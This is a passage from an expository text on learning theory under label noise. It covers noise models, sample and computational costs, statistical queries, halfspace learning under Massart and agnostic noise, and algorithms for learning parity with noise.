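The noise rate η determines how much each disagreement with a label lowers a hypothesis's likelihood. At η = 0.2, each disagreement divides the likelihood by 4, and at η = 0.4 by only 1.5. If one hypothesis disagrees with 20 labels and another with 25, the first has 1,024 times the likelihood of the second at η = 0.2 but only 7.6 times at η = 0.4. As η approaches 0, the penalty for a disagreement grows without limit, and the score becomes a test of whether the hypothesis agrees with every label.

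Likelihood alone rewards memorizing. If no input repeats, a lookup table of the examples has no disagreements, because it stores the wrong labels along with the right ones. To counter this, the learner can give each hypothesis a *prior* probability π(h) before it sees any data. By Bayes' theorem, the *posterior* probability of h given the data is proportional to π(h) times the likelihood. Taking logarithms, the hypothesis with the highest posterior is the one that minimizes

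$$\log_2\frac{1}{\pi(h)} + k\,\log_2\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

If the prior is $2^{-L}$, where L is the length of the hypothesis in bits, the first term is L. Each disagreement adds a fixed number of bits, 2 at η = 0.2 and about 0.58 at η = 0.4. Noisier labels therefore favor simpler rules: a rule that takes ten extra bits to describe must remove at least six disagreements to be more probable than the shorter one at η = 0.2, and at least 18 at η = 0.4.

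The *minimum description length* (MDL) rule makes a similar trade without needing η. Suppose we send the labels to someone who already has the inputs by sending a hypothesis and then a list of the labels it gets wrong. The MDL rule picks the hypothesis that makes the whole message shortest. If a hypothesis gets 200 of 1,000 labels wrong, the list takes about 720 bits, so the message is shorter than the 1,000 bits needed to send the labels one by one if the hypothesis takes fewer than about 280 bits. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, relate this rule to the posterior. The shortest message corresponds to the most probable hypothesis if we set each hypothesis's noise rate to its own error on the sample.

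This interpretation assumes that the labels are random flips of some rule's output. Zhu and Srebro calculated how badly the MDL rule can do without that assumption. If the best available rule has an error of L*, then for the worst prior and distribution the MDL rule's error settles at

$$1 - 2^{-H(L^*)},$$

where H is the binary entropy, however many examples arrive. For L* = 10%, that is 28%. A learner that insists on the shortest rule fitting every label can do much worse, with an error that approaches 100%. The remedy is to penalize long rules more heavily as the data grow. If the learner multiplies the rule's length by about √m, its error falls to L* or below in the limit.

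### Four models of noise

Random flips are the mildest of the standard noise models. Angluin and Laird illustrate them with a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from searches of travelers' luggage. Sometimes a search misses a smuggler's stash, or someone has hidden contraband in an innocent traveler's bag, and the chance of a mistake is the same for every traveler. This noise rate, η, has to be below 1/2, because at 1/2 the labels are coin tosses. The official does not need to know η in advance. No rule has an expected rate of disagreement with the labels below η, and the target's is exactly η, so the lowest observed rate among the rules in H estimates it.

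*Massart noise* allows the flip rate to vary from input to input, up to a limit η. For example, searches might miss more contraband in large suitcases than in handbags, and the learner doesn't know which bags are harder to search. Sloan (1989), in *Computational Learning Theory*, studied an equivalent model in which an adversary controls each label with probability η and may leave it correct.

The limit on the noise rate must hold for every input, not just on average. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, a and b, which the target labels 1. Input a makes up 10% of the data, and noise flips its label 60% of the time. Input b makes up the other 90%, and its label is flipped 48% of the time. The target disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that labels a 0 and b 1 disagrees with only 47.2%. With more data, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements becomes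 more likely to choose the wrong one.

Agnostic learning does not assume that a target exists. The learner must reach an error of at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the lowest error of any hypothesis in H.

In the *malicious* model, an adversary replaces the whole example, including its input, with probability η. The adversary knows the target, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner, however slow, can guarantee an error below ε unless

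$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For 10% error, the limit on the noise rate is about 9.1%. A simplified version of their argument uses two rules that agree on an input v but disagree on an input u. The distribution D gives u probability ε and v the rest. The adversary always supplies u with the wrong label. Correctly labeled copies of u then appear with probability (1 − η)ε and mislabeled ones with probability η. At η = ε/(1+ε) these probabilities are equal, so u appears with each label equally often, whichever rule is the target. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error of ε.

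The conjunction learner ignores negative examples, which is also a weakness when the data is noisy. Kearns and Li showed that if δ is small enough, no learner that uses only positive examples can learn conjunctions over n attributes with a malicious error rate of ε/(n−1) or more. For 100 attributes and ε = 0.1, that is about one bad example in a thousand.

Much of the damage comes from the adversary's control over the inputs. Sloan found that learners can tolerate a lot of malicious mislabeling but only a little attribute noise, even when that noise is random.

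### The cost in examples

Under random flips, the number of examples required depends on how easily the learner can tell the target from a bad rule. Let h have error d, meaning that it differs from the target on a fraction d of inputs. It disagrees with a noisy label in two cases. Either h is wrong and noise left the label alone, or h is right and noise flipped the label. The total probability is

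$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

The target has d = 0, so its rate is η. A hypothesis with an error above ε has a rate above η + ε(1−2η). Noise therefore shrinks the gap between them from ε to ε(1−2η).

A rate measured on m examples typically strays from its true value by an amount proportional to 1/√m. To detect a gap of s, the learner therefore needs on the order of 1/s² examples. More exactly, Hoeffding's inequality says that a measured rate is too high by s/2 or more with probability at most $e^{-ms^2/2}$, and the same holds for rates that are too low. Setting s = ε(1−2η) and applying the union bound to all of H, as in the noiseless case, gives Angluin and Laird's bound:

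$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}.$$

With that many examples, a hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest of them has an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The table gives the bound for conjunctions on 100 attributes, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Noise rate η | Labels the target disagrees with | Labels a rule with 10% error disagrees with | Examples that suffice |
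|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 23,000 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 35,000 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 26% | 63,000 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 42% | 568,000 |
| 0.49 | 49% | 49.2% | 57 million |

Even with no noise, this bound is twenty times the Occam bound of 1,129. It is larger because the proof compares two rates, whereas a learner with perfect labels can reject a rule after one mistake. Angluin and Laird mention a better bound by Laird that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

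Noise does increase the number of examples needed by the factor 1/(1−2η)², as a simple case shows. Suppose H contains only two rules, which disagree on every input. Each label then agrees with exactly one of them, and that rule is the target with probability 1 − η. After m labels, the target leads by (1−2η)m agreements on average, while chance moves the lead up or down by up to about √m. The average lead exceeds this random variation once m is greater than about 1/(1−2η)², which is 25 labels at η = 0.4 and 2,500 at η = 0.49.

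For agnostic learning, the same calculation with a gap of ε gives 23,000 examples. This is fewer than the 63,000 for random flips at η = 0.2, even though agnostic noise is more severe, because the agnostic learner's goal is less strict. The rule it finds may have an error rate on the noisy labels up to 10 percentage points higher than the best rule's. With random flips at η = 0.2, such a rule could differ from the target on one input in six.

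### The cost in computing

Half a million examples are not many for a computer, but Angluin and Laird proved that finding the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest examples is NP-hard, even for conjunctions without negations.

Their proof uses nearly the same examples as the coloring proof for 3-term DNFs, but it reduces from the NP-hard problem of finding a graph's smallest vertex cover. A *vertex cover* is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. As before, each vertex becomes a positive example with a single 0, and each edge becomes a negative example with two 0s, but the reduction now repeats every edge example n + 1 times.

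In the graph with edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4, vertices 1 and 3 form a cover. The matching conjunction, "x₁ and x₃", correctly rejects every edge example, because each has a 0 in position 1 or position 3. It also wrongly rejects the examples for vertices 1 and 3, which makes two disagreements. In general, each attribute in the conjunction adds one disagreement, and each uncovered edge adds n + 1, so a conjunction with the fewest disagreements gives a smallest vertex cover. Without noise, a conjunction that fits all the examples can be found in one pass through the data.

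For halfspaces, even finding a rough fit is computationally hard in the worst case. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra, and separately Vitaly Feldman and colleagues, proved in 2006 that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that agrees with 51% of the labels, even if some halfspace agrees with 99%.

These results do not show that random flips make learning intractable. The disagreements in the vertex cover proof come from the structure of a graph, not from chance. A learner facing random flips only needs a rule close to the target, even if another rule disagrees with fewer examples in the sample. Angluin and Laird's algorithm uses this freedom to learn conjunctions, and k-CNFs more generally, in polynomial time at any noise rate below 1/2. It evaluates each condition or clause separately instead of scoring whole formulas.

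### Learning from averages

Kearns's *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* turned this approach into a general method. In a *statistical query*, the learner asks for the probability that a random labeled example has some property, and gets an answer that may be off by up to a tolerance τ. The learner sees only these answers and never an individual example.

Conjunctions are easy to learn this way. For each of the 2n possible conditions, the learner requests an estimate of the probability that an example violates the condition and still has the label 1. It sets the tolerance τ to ε/(4n) and keeps every condition whose estimate is at most τ. The true probability is 0 for every condition in the target, so the learner keeps all of them. Any other condition it keeps has a true probability of at most 2τ = ε/(2n). It keeps at most 2n conditions, so together they cause an error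 of at most ε.

With noisy data, the learner can work out what the answers would have been without noise. Let q be the probability that an input violates the condition, which the learner can measure without looking at labels. Let p be the probability that it violates the condition and its true label is 1. The probability of a violation with a *noisy* label of 1 is

$$p' = (1-\eta)p + \eta(q-p) = \eta q + (1-2\eta)p,$$

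$$\text{so}\quad p = \frac{p' - \eta q}{1-2\eta}.$$

For example, suppose η = 0.2 and half of all inputs violate some condition. If 10% of the examples violate it and have the label 1, then p = (0.10 − 0.10)/0.6 = 0. Noise accounts for all the apparent counterexamples, so the learner keeps the condition. If the figure is 13%, then p = (0.13 − 0.10)/0.6 = 0.05, and the learner must drop the condition.

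Dividing by 1 − 2η magnifies sampling error, so the number of examples again grows with 1/(1−2η)². For 100 attributes, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.2, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 200 million examples for this learner, some 3,000 times the bound for a learner with unlimited time. But this learner needs only about 40 billion simple checks, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes, while an exhaustive search would have to score 5 × 10⁴⁷ conjunctions. If only a few attributes matter, the number of examples grows only logarithmically with n for a more careful algorithm by Kearns.

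The correction formula uses η, but the learner doesn't need to know its value in advance. Kearns's method tries a series of closely spaced guesses for η, produces a hypothesis for each, and keeps the hypothesis that agrees best with a fresh set of noisy examples.

Kearns proved that any family of rules efficiently learnable with statistical queries is also efficiently learnable when labels are flipped at random. He found that this covers practically every family then known to be efficiently learnable, with the notable exception of parities.

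The correction fails under Massart noise because the learner no longer knows how much noise to subtract. Suppose half of all inputs violate a condition, and 10% of all examples both violate it and have the label 1. If noise flips 20% of the labels on the violating inputs, the condition may belong to the target. If noise flips none of those labels, then p = 0.10 and the condition is wrong. Both cases obey the limit η = 0.2, and the query returns the same answer in both.

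### Halfspaces under different kinds of noise

A learner can find a halfspace by linear programming when the labels are correct. Wrong labels make the program's inequalities contradict each other, and the best efficient guarantee then depends on where the errors come from. The table measures error against the noisy labels, so even the target has an error of η under random flips. Here d is the number of attributes.

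| Noise | Inputs | Error an efficient learner can guarantee | Obstacle to doing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | any | η + ε | none, since OPT = η |
| Massart | any | η + ε, even if OPT is much smaller | beating a constant fraction of η would break LWE |
| Agnostic | any | nothing useful | hard even if OPT is close to 0 |
| Agnostic | log-concave | C·OPT + ε for some constant C | OPT + ε takes about $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ steps even for Gaussian inputs |

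Avrim Blum and colleagues solved the case of random flips in 1996, and Edith Cohen found a proper learner a year later.

An efficient algorithm for Massart noise took much longer to find. Sloan asked in 1988 whether one existed even for "or"s of attributes, a special kind of halfspace. Three decades later, nobody knew how to efficiently guarantee an error as high as 49% when the noise rate was at most 1%. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm, with an error of η + ε.

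Their algorithm looks for weights w that minimize a penalty. Put the threshold at 0, so that w·x, the weighted sum for input x, is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. For each example that w gets wrong, the penalty is (1−λ)|w·x|. For each one it gets right, there is a reward of λ|w·x|. If err(x) is the probability that w gets the label of x wrong, the average penalty at x is

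$$\bigl(\mathrm{err}(x) - \lambda\bigr)\,|w\cdot x|.$$

When λ is slightly above η, the target's average penalty is negative because its error rate is at most η at every input. The best weights w must do at least as well, so their average penalty is also negative. Therefore, for some cutoff T, the error rate of w is below λ among the inputs with |w·x| ≥ T, though w may be inaccurate on other inputs. If the rate were λ or more for every cutoff, the average penalty could not be negative.

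The algorithm uses w to label the inputs beyond the cutoff, sets them aside and repeats the process on the rest. This produces a chain of halfspaces, each labeling inputs that the earlier ones left undecided. The learner is improper because it outputs this chain instead of a single halfspace, though later researchers found an efficient proper learner.

This guarantee can be far from the best possible error. If noise flips 20% of the labels in one rare group of inputs and none elsewhere, OPT might be 0.1%, but the algorithm's error is only guaranteed to be about 20% or less. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) showed that statistical query algorithms can't do much better. In *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022), Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues extended this to all polynomial-time algorithms, including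 improper ones, assuming that LWE takes nearly exponential time. Under that assumption, no such algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant fraction of η, even when OPT is almost as small as 1 divided by a polynomial in the number of attributes.

Their proof turns LWE samples into labeled examples by keeping some samples and discarding others. The labels follow a halfspace with a little Massart noise if the samples have a secret, and are almost independent of the inputs if the samples are random, so a learner with low error could tell the two cases apart. The result leaves little room for improvement, because if OPT is much smaller than ε divided by the number of attributes, a large enough sample will probably contain no errors, and linear programming works again.

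Well-behaved inputs make the problem easier. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) cites polynomial-time algorithms that recover the target to any accuracy when inputs are uniform on a sphere. Thresholds away from the center are harder to learn. For Gaussian inputs, *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) gives an algorithm with near-optimal error that also tests whether its assumptions hold. The number of samples it needs is a power of d, with an exponent that grows roughly as 1/(1−2η)², which is about 3 at η = 0.2 and 25 at η = 0.4.

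In the agnostic case, assumptions about the inputs are essential. Amit Daniely showed in 2016 that if a standard problem about random formulas is hard, then for arbitrary inputs it is hard to do even slightly better than a coin toss when OPT is close to 0. For Gaussian inputs, an algorithm can reach an error of OPT + ε in roughly $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ steps. According to *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026), this running time is essentially optimal for statistical query algorithms, and a nearly matching lower bound holds for all algorithms if LWE is hard enough. At ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 100, ignoring constants.

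Proper learners have been slower still. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) cites one whose exponent grows as 1/ε⁴. It also cites a faster proper learner that can choose inputs and ask for their labels. That learner's running time is polynomial in the number of attributes, plus a term that depends only on ε but is enormous when ε is small.

A learner can avoid large exponents by accepting an error of a constant times OPT. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, 2026) gives a proper, polynomial-time learner that reaches error C·OPT + ε, for an unspecified constant C. It works when the inputs have a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a convex shape. The best earlier proper learner for halfspaces with arbitrary thresholds had an error that grew roughly with the square root of OPT, which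 is 1% when OPT is 0.01%.

The difficult case is a halfspace that outputs 1 on only a small fraction p of inputs. A rule that always outputs 0 is then nearly right, and there are few positive examples to learn from. Zheng's algorithm finds a region that contains a fraction of inputs proportional to p, in which both labels are common, and learns a halfspace there. If the region holds 5% of inputs and OPT is 0.1%, all the noise might lie inside the region, making the noise rate there 2%. A halfspace with an error of a few times 2% inside the region could still be inaccurate elsewhere. But Zheng proved that if two halfspaces nearly agree inside such a region, their disagreement over the whole space is at most a constant times p times their disagreement inside. The factor p cancels the increase in noise, so the overall error is at most a constant times 0.1%.

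### When noise costs a fast learner more

For conjunctions under random flips, the sample sizes for both the slow learner and the statistical query learner grow with 1/(1−2η)². But noise can hurt fast learners more than slow ones. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) identifies an exponent that predicts the size of this difference.

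They study a problem with numerical outputs instead of 0/1 labels. Each input x consists of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the output is

$$y = \sqrt{\lambda}\,\sigma(w\cdot x) + \xi.$$

Here σ is a known function, w is a hidden direction, ξ is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and λ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The learner has to find a direction that correlates with w. The *noise sensitivity exponent*, β*, is the smallest positive whole number β for which

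$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma(z)^\beta\,(z^2-1)\bigr] \neq 0,$$

where z is a standard Gaussian number.

Defilippis and colleagues proved that, for even functions σ with a finite β*, a learner with unlimited time needs about d/λ examples when the signal is weak, while the best algorithm in a broad family of fast iterative methods needs about $d/\lambda^{\beta^*}$. For σ(z) = z², β* is 1, so both requirements grow at the same rate. For σ(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, β* is 2. At λ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the learner with unlimited time then needs 100 examples per dimension and the fast algorithm needs 10,000.

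The exponent depends on whether the learner can find w using y itself or needs y². If β* is 1, inputs with a large |w·x| have a higher or lower output on average, so the learner can use y. If β* is 2, the average of y gives no useful information about w, but the average of y² does. The signal in y is proportional to √λ, while the signal in y² is proportional to λ, which is much smaller when λ is small. Since the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the signal, it rises from 1/λ when β* is 1 to 1/λ² when β* is 2.

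Exponents above 2 are possible but usually require a specially constructed σ. Every polynomial of degree below 20 that the theorem covers has an exponent of 1 or 2. The slow learner's 1/λ is the counterpart of 1/(1−2η)², because noise scales the signal by √λ here and by 1 − 2η under random flips. The theorem covers only Gaussian noise added to numerical outputs. Its lower bound applies to one family of algorithms, so a different kind of fast algorithm might need fewer examples.

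The same exponent appears when the output is a sum of p functions, each with its own hidden direction. When the learner looks for one direction, the other p − 1 act like noise, so the effective signal strength is 1/p. For 100 directions and a symmetric σ with β* = 2, a learner with unlimited time needs on the order of 100 examples per dimension to begin telling the directions apart, while the fast methods need on the order of 10,000.

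## Finding a parity rule from noisy labels

*Learning parity with noise*, or LPN, is the problem of finding a parity rule from uniformly random inputs when noise flips each label with probability η. It combines all three difficulties: there are 2ⁿ candidate rules, a sample even slightly too small does not determine the right one, and Gaussian elimination, which finds a parity quickly from correct labels, fails if even one of the labels it uses is wrong.

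With 100 attributes and η = 0.1, each label is wrong 10% of the time and carries at most 1 − H(0.1) = 0.531 bits of information about the target, where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1−η) log₂(1−η). Identifying one of 2¹⁰⁰ parities takes 100 bits, so a learner needs at least 100/0.531, or about 188, examples. That number is nearly enough, because the target disagrees with about a tenth of the labels and any other parity with about half. The target has the fewest disagreements a little more than half the time with 190 examples, and more than 95% of the time with 250. But no computer could find it by trying every parity, even if the labels were all correct.

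### Waiting for clean equations

A learner can instead draw 100 independent equations and solve them, hoping that every label is correct. It then tests the resulting parity on 100 fresh examples. The target parity disagrees with about 10 of these labels and a wrong parity with about 50, so the test is reliable. If the parity fails, the learner draws another 100 equations.

All 100 labels in a draw are correct with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about once in 37,600 draws. Each elimination takes about a million steps, so an ordinary computer can finish in minutes. With 500 attributes, the probability falls to 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³, and a computer trying a billion draws per second would need more than two million years on average.

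The expected number of draws is 1/(1−η)ⁿ, which is about $e^{\eta n}$ when η is small. If η is (ln n)/n, that is only about n draws. With 1,000 attributes, for example, 0.7% noise requires about a thousand draws. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and Li, 2026) therefore treats noise rates around (log n)/n as easy and irrelevant to cryptography. *Learning Sparse Parity with Noise in Linear Samples* (Chen, Shu and Zhou, 2024) reports that cryptographers already consider LPN hard at a noise rate of (log² n)/n, only a factor of log n higher, and that waiting for clean equations is still the best known method when η is below about 1/√n.

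### How errors add up

The learner could also accept some wrong labels and hope to average them out. Gaussian elimination finds out whether x₁ belongs to the target by adding equations until only s₁ is left. With 100 attributes, it typically adds about 50 equations. The sum of their labels gives the right value of s₁ only if an even number of them are wrong.

To calculate how often this happens, give each label the value +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The average value is (1−η) − η = 1 − 2η. The product of t such values is +1 exactly when the sum of the t labels is right. Because the errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, (1−2η)ᵗ. The sum is therefore right with probability

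$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(1-2\eta)^t.$$

If the learner has many independent sums for the same unknown, it can take a majority vote. The table shows how many votes the learner needs, by Hoeffding's inequality, to get all 100 unknowns right with 95% confidence at η = 0.1.

| Equations in each sum | Sums that are right | Votes per unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 24 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 91 |
| 8 | 58.4% | 540 |
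| 16 | 51.4% | 19,200 |
| 50 | 50.0007% | 7.5 × 10¹⁰ |

Voting works well if the sums are short, but Gaussian elimination produces long ones. There may be no short sums to find with only 250 examples, but if the learner has far more examples than it needs to determine the rule, short sums exist and it can look for them.

### The Blum-Kalai-Wasserman algorithm

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found a way to produce short sums by canceling many attributes at once. Their algorithm, first circulated in 2000, works as follows:

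1. Divide the n attributes into r blocks of ℓ attributes each, and draw r·2^ℓ examples.
2. Sort the examples into buckets according to their last block. There are at most 2^ℓ buckets.
3. In each bucket, pick one example at random, add it to all the others and then discard it. The inputs in a bucket agree on the last block, so every sum has only 0s there.
4. Do the same for the next block from the end, and continue until only the first block can contain 1s. Each round discards at most 2^ℓ examples, so at least 2^ℓ sums remain.
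5. Look for the input 100…0 among them. Only 2^ℓ inputs are possible at this stage, so it appears about 63% of the time. Its label is one vote on s₁.
6. Repeat with new examples and take the majority. To find the other unknowns, move each attribute in turn to the front.

Suppose the target is the parity of x₁ and x₄, and the six attributes are split into three blocks of two. The sample includes 11 01 10, 01 10 10 and 10 01 01, each with label 0, and 10 10 01 with label 1. The first two inputs share the last block 10 and add up to 10 11 00. The other two share the last block 01 and add up to 00 11 00. These two sums share the middle block 11 and add up to 10 00 00. The four labels add up to 1, which gives one vote that x₁ belongs to the target.

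Each round doubles the number of labels in a sum, so after r − 1 rounds a sum contains 2^(r−1) of them. Using more blocks reduces the number of buckets but makes the votes less reliable. Blum and colleagues balance the two by setting r to ½ log₂ n and ℓ to 2n/log₂ n. Each vote then adds up about √n/2 labels. The number of votes grows exponentially in √n, which is small compared with the 2^ℓ examples behind each vote. In total the algorithm uses

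$$2^{O(n/\log n)}$$

examples and about as much time, for any fixed noise rate below 1/2.

An exponent of n/log n is only slightly smaller than n, and whether it helps depends on the noise rate. The next table compares the two methods for 100 attributes, using the best number of blocks at each noise rate and the same 95% confidence for the votes.

| Noise rate | Examples drawn while waiting for clean equations | Blocks | Labels per vote | Examples drawn by the block algorithm |
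|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8 million | 4 | 8 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.4 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 4 | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

At η = 0.4, the block algorithm needs about three million times fewer examples, but at η = 0.1 it needs about 30,000 times more. In this basic form, it would catch up at η = 0.1 only with thousands of attributes.

Blum and colleagues point out that large samples contain much shorter sums than the ones the algorithm finds, since the number of small sets of examples soon exceeds the number of possible inputs. If a fast algorithm could find a set of examples that adds up to a given input and is at most a constant factor larger than the smallest such set, LPN would take only $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ time.

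Cryptographers have adapted the method to LWE, where the numbers are modulo q instead of modulo 2. *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (2026) describes versions that put two equations in the same bucket if their inputs match after rounding. Rounding reduces the number of buckets, but the blocks no longer cancel exactly, and the small remainders add to the noise.

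### Making examples out of examples

An attacker who intercepts messages can't usually collect $2^{n/\log n}$ of them. Lyubashevsky showed in 2005 that $n^{1+\gamma}$ examples are enough, for any small constant γ > 0, if the running time can rise to $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$. The learner adds up random sets of about n/log n of the original examples to make as many synthetic examples as it needs, then runs the block algorithm on those, as Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026) summarize in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*.

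The sets must be this large for the synthetic inputs to look random. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, so there must be at least that many sets to choose from. With $n^{1+\gamma}$ examples, sets of size q give roughly $n^{\gamma q}$ choices, which reaches 2ⁿ when q is about n/(γ log₂ n).

Each synthetic label is therefore already a sum of about n/log n noisy labels and is barely better than a coin toss. The block algorithm can double the size of the sums only about log log n times before the number of votes becomes too large. With so few blocks, each must contain about n/log log n attributes, and these larger blocks make the running time longer.

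With even fewer examples, the method has no advantage. Chen and colleagues note that every known algorithm for LPN at a constant noise rate takes at least exponential time when the number of examples is n times a fixed power of log n. So for 250 examples with 100 attributes, the theory offers little beyond guessing which labels are correct.

In September 2026, Kothari and colleagues wrote that nobody had improved on the form of either running time in more than twenty years. They studied a different task, *refutation*, in which the algorithm is given labels that are coin tosses and must prove that no parity agrees with more than a fraction 1/2 + ε of them. A single label can appear in so many short sums that it distorts the overall count, so short sums alone don't prove this. Kothari and colleagues instead divide the buckets into groups of equal size and combine all pairs within each group.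 If some parity agreed with a fraction 1/2 + ε of the original labels, it would then agree with at least about 1/2 + ε² of the combined ones. The excess over 1/2 shrinks in each round but can't vanish, so finding no excess at the end proves that no parity agreed with that many of the original labels.

This algorithm matches the running times of the two search algorithms. By contrast, sum-of-squares methods need a level proportional to n, and thus exponential time, to refute a closely related kind of random system. A proof that these methods fail on LPN would therefore be weak evidence that LPN is hard.

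### Parities on a few attributes

Suppose the learner knows that the target involves only k of the n attributes. As with juntas, the number of sets to try then grows roughly as nᵏ, and it is about 2.6 × 10²³ for 1,000 attributes and k = 10. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to k log(n/k).

Because of the noise, the learner can't discard a set after one contradiction and has to score each set against the labels. The problem is at least as hard as learning several richer families from uniformly random inputs. For example, an efficient algorithm for noisy parities on k attributes would also learn DNFs with 2ᵏ terms.

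Gregory Valiant, in *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas*, reduced the running time by splitting the k relevant attributes into two halves. If 0 is written as +1 and 1 as −1, adding modulo 2 becomes multiplying, so without noise the label is the product of the relevant attributes. Multiplying the label by half of them therefore leaves the product of the other half. For every set of k/2 attributes, the learner makes a column containing their product in each example, and a second copy of that column multiplied by the labels. It then has to find a column in the first collection that matches one in the second unusually often. Noise makes the match imperfect, but unrelated columns agree only about half the time.

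There are about $n^{k/2}$ columns in each collection, so comparing every pair would still take about nᵏ steps. Valiant adds columns together in groups, so that a single comparison between two groups covers many pairs, and carries out the comparisons by matrix multiplication. A related method in the same paper takes about

$$n^{\omega k/3}$$

steps, where two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about $n^\omega$ steps. With the best bound on ω known when Valiant published the method in 2012, this was below $n^{0.80k}$.

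The noise rate affects this running time only through a factor polynomial in 1/(1−2η). In an earlier algorithm by Grigorescu, Reyzin and Vempala, noise changes the exponent, which is about (1 + 4η²)k/2. At η = 0.1 the exponent is 0.52k, which makes the algorithm faster than Valiant's, but at η = 0.4 it rises to 0.82k.

For 1,000 attributes and k = 10, $n^{0.80k}$ is 10²⁴, which is more than the number of sets of ten attributes. This is because nᵏ overstates the work of exhaustive search by counting the same ten attributes in every order. Chen and colleagues improved the bound to about $(n/k)^{\omega k/3}$. Using the bound they cite for ω, 2.372, this is about 6.5 × 10¹⁵ here, ignoring lower-order factors. The number of examples their method needs grows only slightly faster than k.

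They also give a simpler algorithm for low noise. It picks k/η attributes at random, draws about as many examples, and solves for those attributes alone. This works if the chosen attributes include all the relevant ones and the examples' labels are all correct. At η = 0.05, with the same n and k, the algorithm picks 200 attributes. These include all ten relevant ones about once in 12 million tries, and 200 labels are all correct about once in 28,500. Both happen together about once in 330 billion rounds. With eight million steps per round, that is nearly 3 × 10¹⁸ steps, about 100,000 times fewer than the number of possible sets of ten attributes. Solving for all 1,000 attributes instead would take about 2 × 10²² attempts to draw enough examples with only correct labels.

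### Why averages reveal so little

Nobody has proved that LPN is hard for every algorithm. Kearns first proved that it is hard for statistical query algorithms, which see only approximate averages over the data. His proof needs no unproved assumption, not even P ≠ NP, and applies even when the labels are correct.

We continue to write labels as +1 and −1, and let χ_S(x) be the label that the parity on the subset S gives to x. If S and T are different subsets, their parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average of χ_S(x)χ_T(x) over all inputs is 0 and the two parities are uncorrelated.

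A statistical query asks how often an example has some property. The answer can be split into a part A that is the same for every target and a part that depends on the target:

$$A + \mathbb{E}\bigl[g(x)\,\chi_S(x)\bigr].$$

Here g(x) is half the difference that changing the label from −1 to +1 makes to whether x has the property, so it is never larger than 1/2 in absolute value. Since the parities are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular axes in a space of 2ⁿ dimensions, and Pythagoras's theorem limits the total:

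$$\sum_S \mathbb{E}\bigl[g(x)\,\chi_S(x)\bigr]^2 = \mathbb{E}\bigl[g(x)^2\bigr] \le \frac{1}{4}.$$

At most 1/(4τ²) parities can therefore have a second part larger than the tolerance τ. For the others, A alone is an acceptable answer, so if the learner gets A every time, each query rules out at most 1/(4τ²) parities. With 100 attributes and τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most 250,000 of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ parities, and eliminating them all would take about 5 × 10²⁴ queries. The learner also can't do well by guessing without identifying the target, because the same inequality shows that any one hypothesis is noticeably correlated with only a few parities.

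Blum and colleagues cite a general form of this result. If a family contains d nearly uncorrelated rules, a statistical query algorithm needs at least ½d^(1/3) queries or a tolerance of at most 2/d^(1/3) to do noticeably better than chance.

The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination, because it works with individual examples. Nor does it apply to the block algorithm, which can handle noisy labels. Blum and colleagues used the block algorithm to show that statistical queries cannot learn every family that is efficiently learnable under random flips, a question Kearns's work had left open. They considered parities that involve only the first log n · log log n attributes. For n = 65,536, that means 64 attributes and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ parities, which the block algorithm can handle with three blocks of at most 22 attributes and sums of four labels. The algorithm's running time for this family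 is polynomial in n, but the number of uncorrelated parities grows faster than any polynomial, so statistical queries fail.

Asking about several examples at once does not remove the obstacle. A learner could ask, for example, how often two random examples have the same label and an even number of 1s in common. Blum and colleagues proved that if a learner can learn a family of rules by asking about up to O(log n) examples at a time, then a learner using ordinary queries can do at least slightly better than chance.

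### Training by gradients

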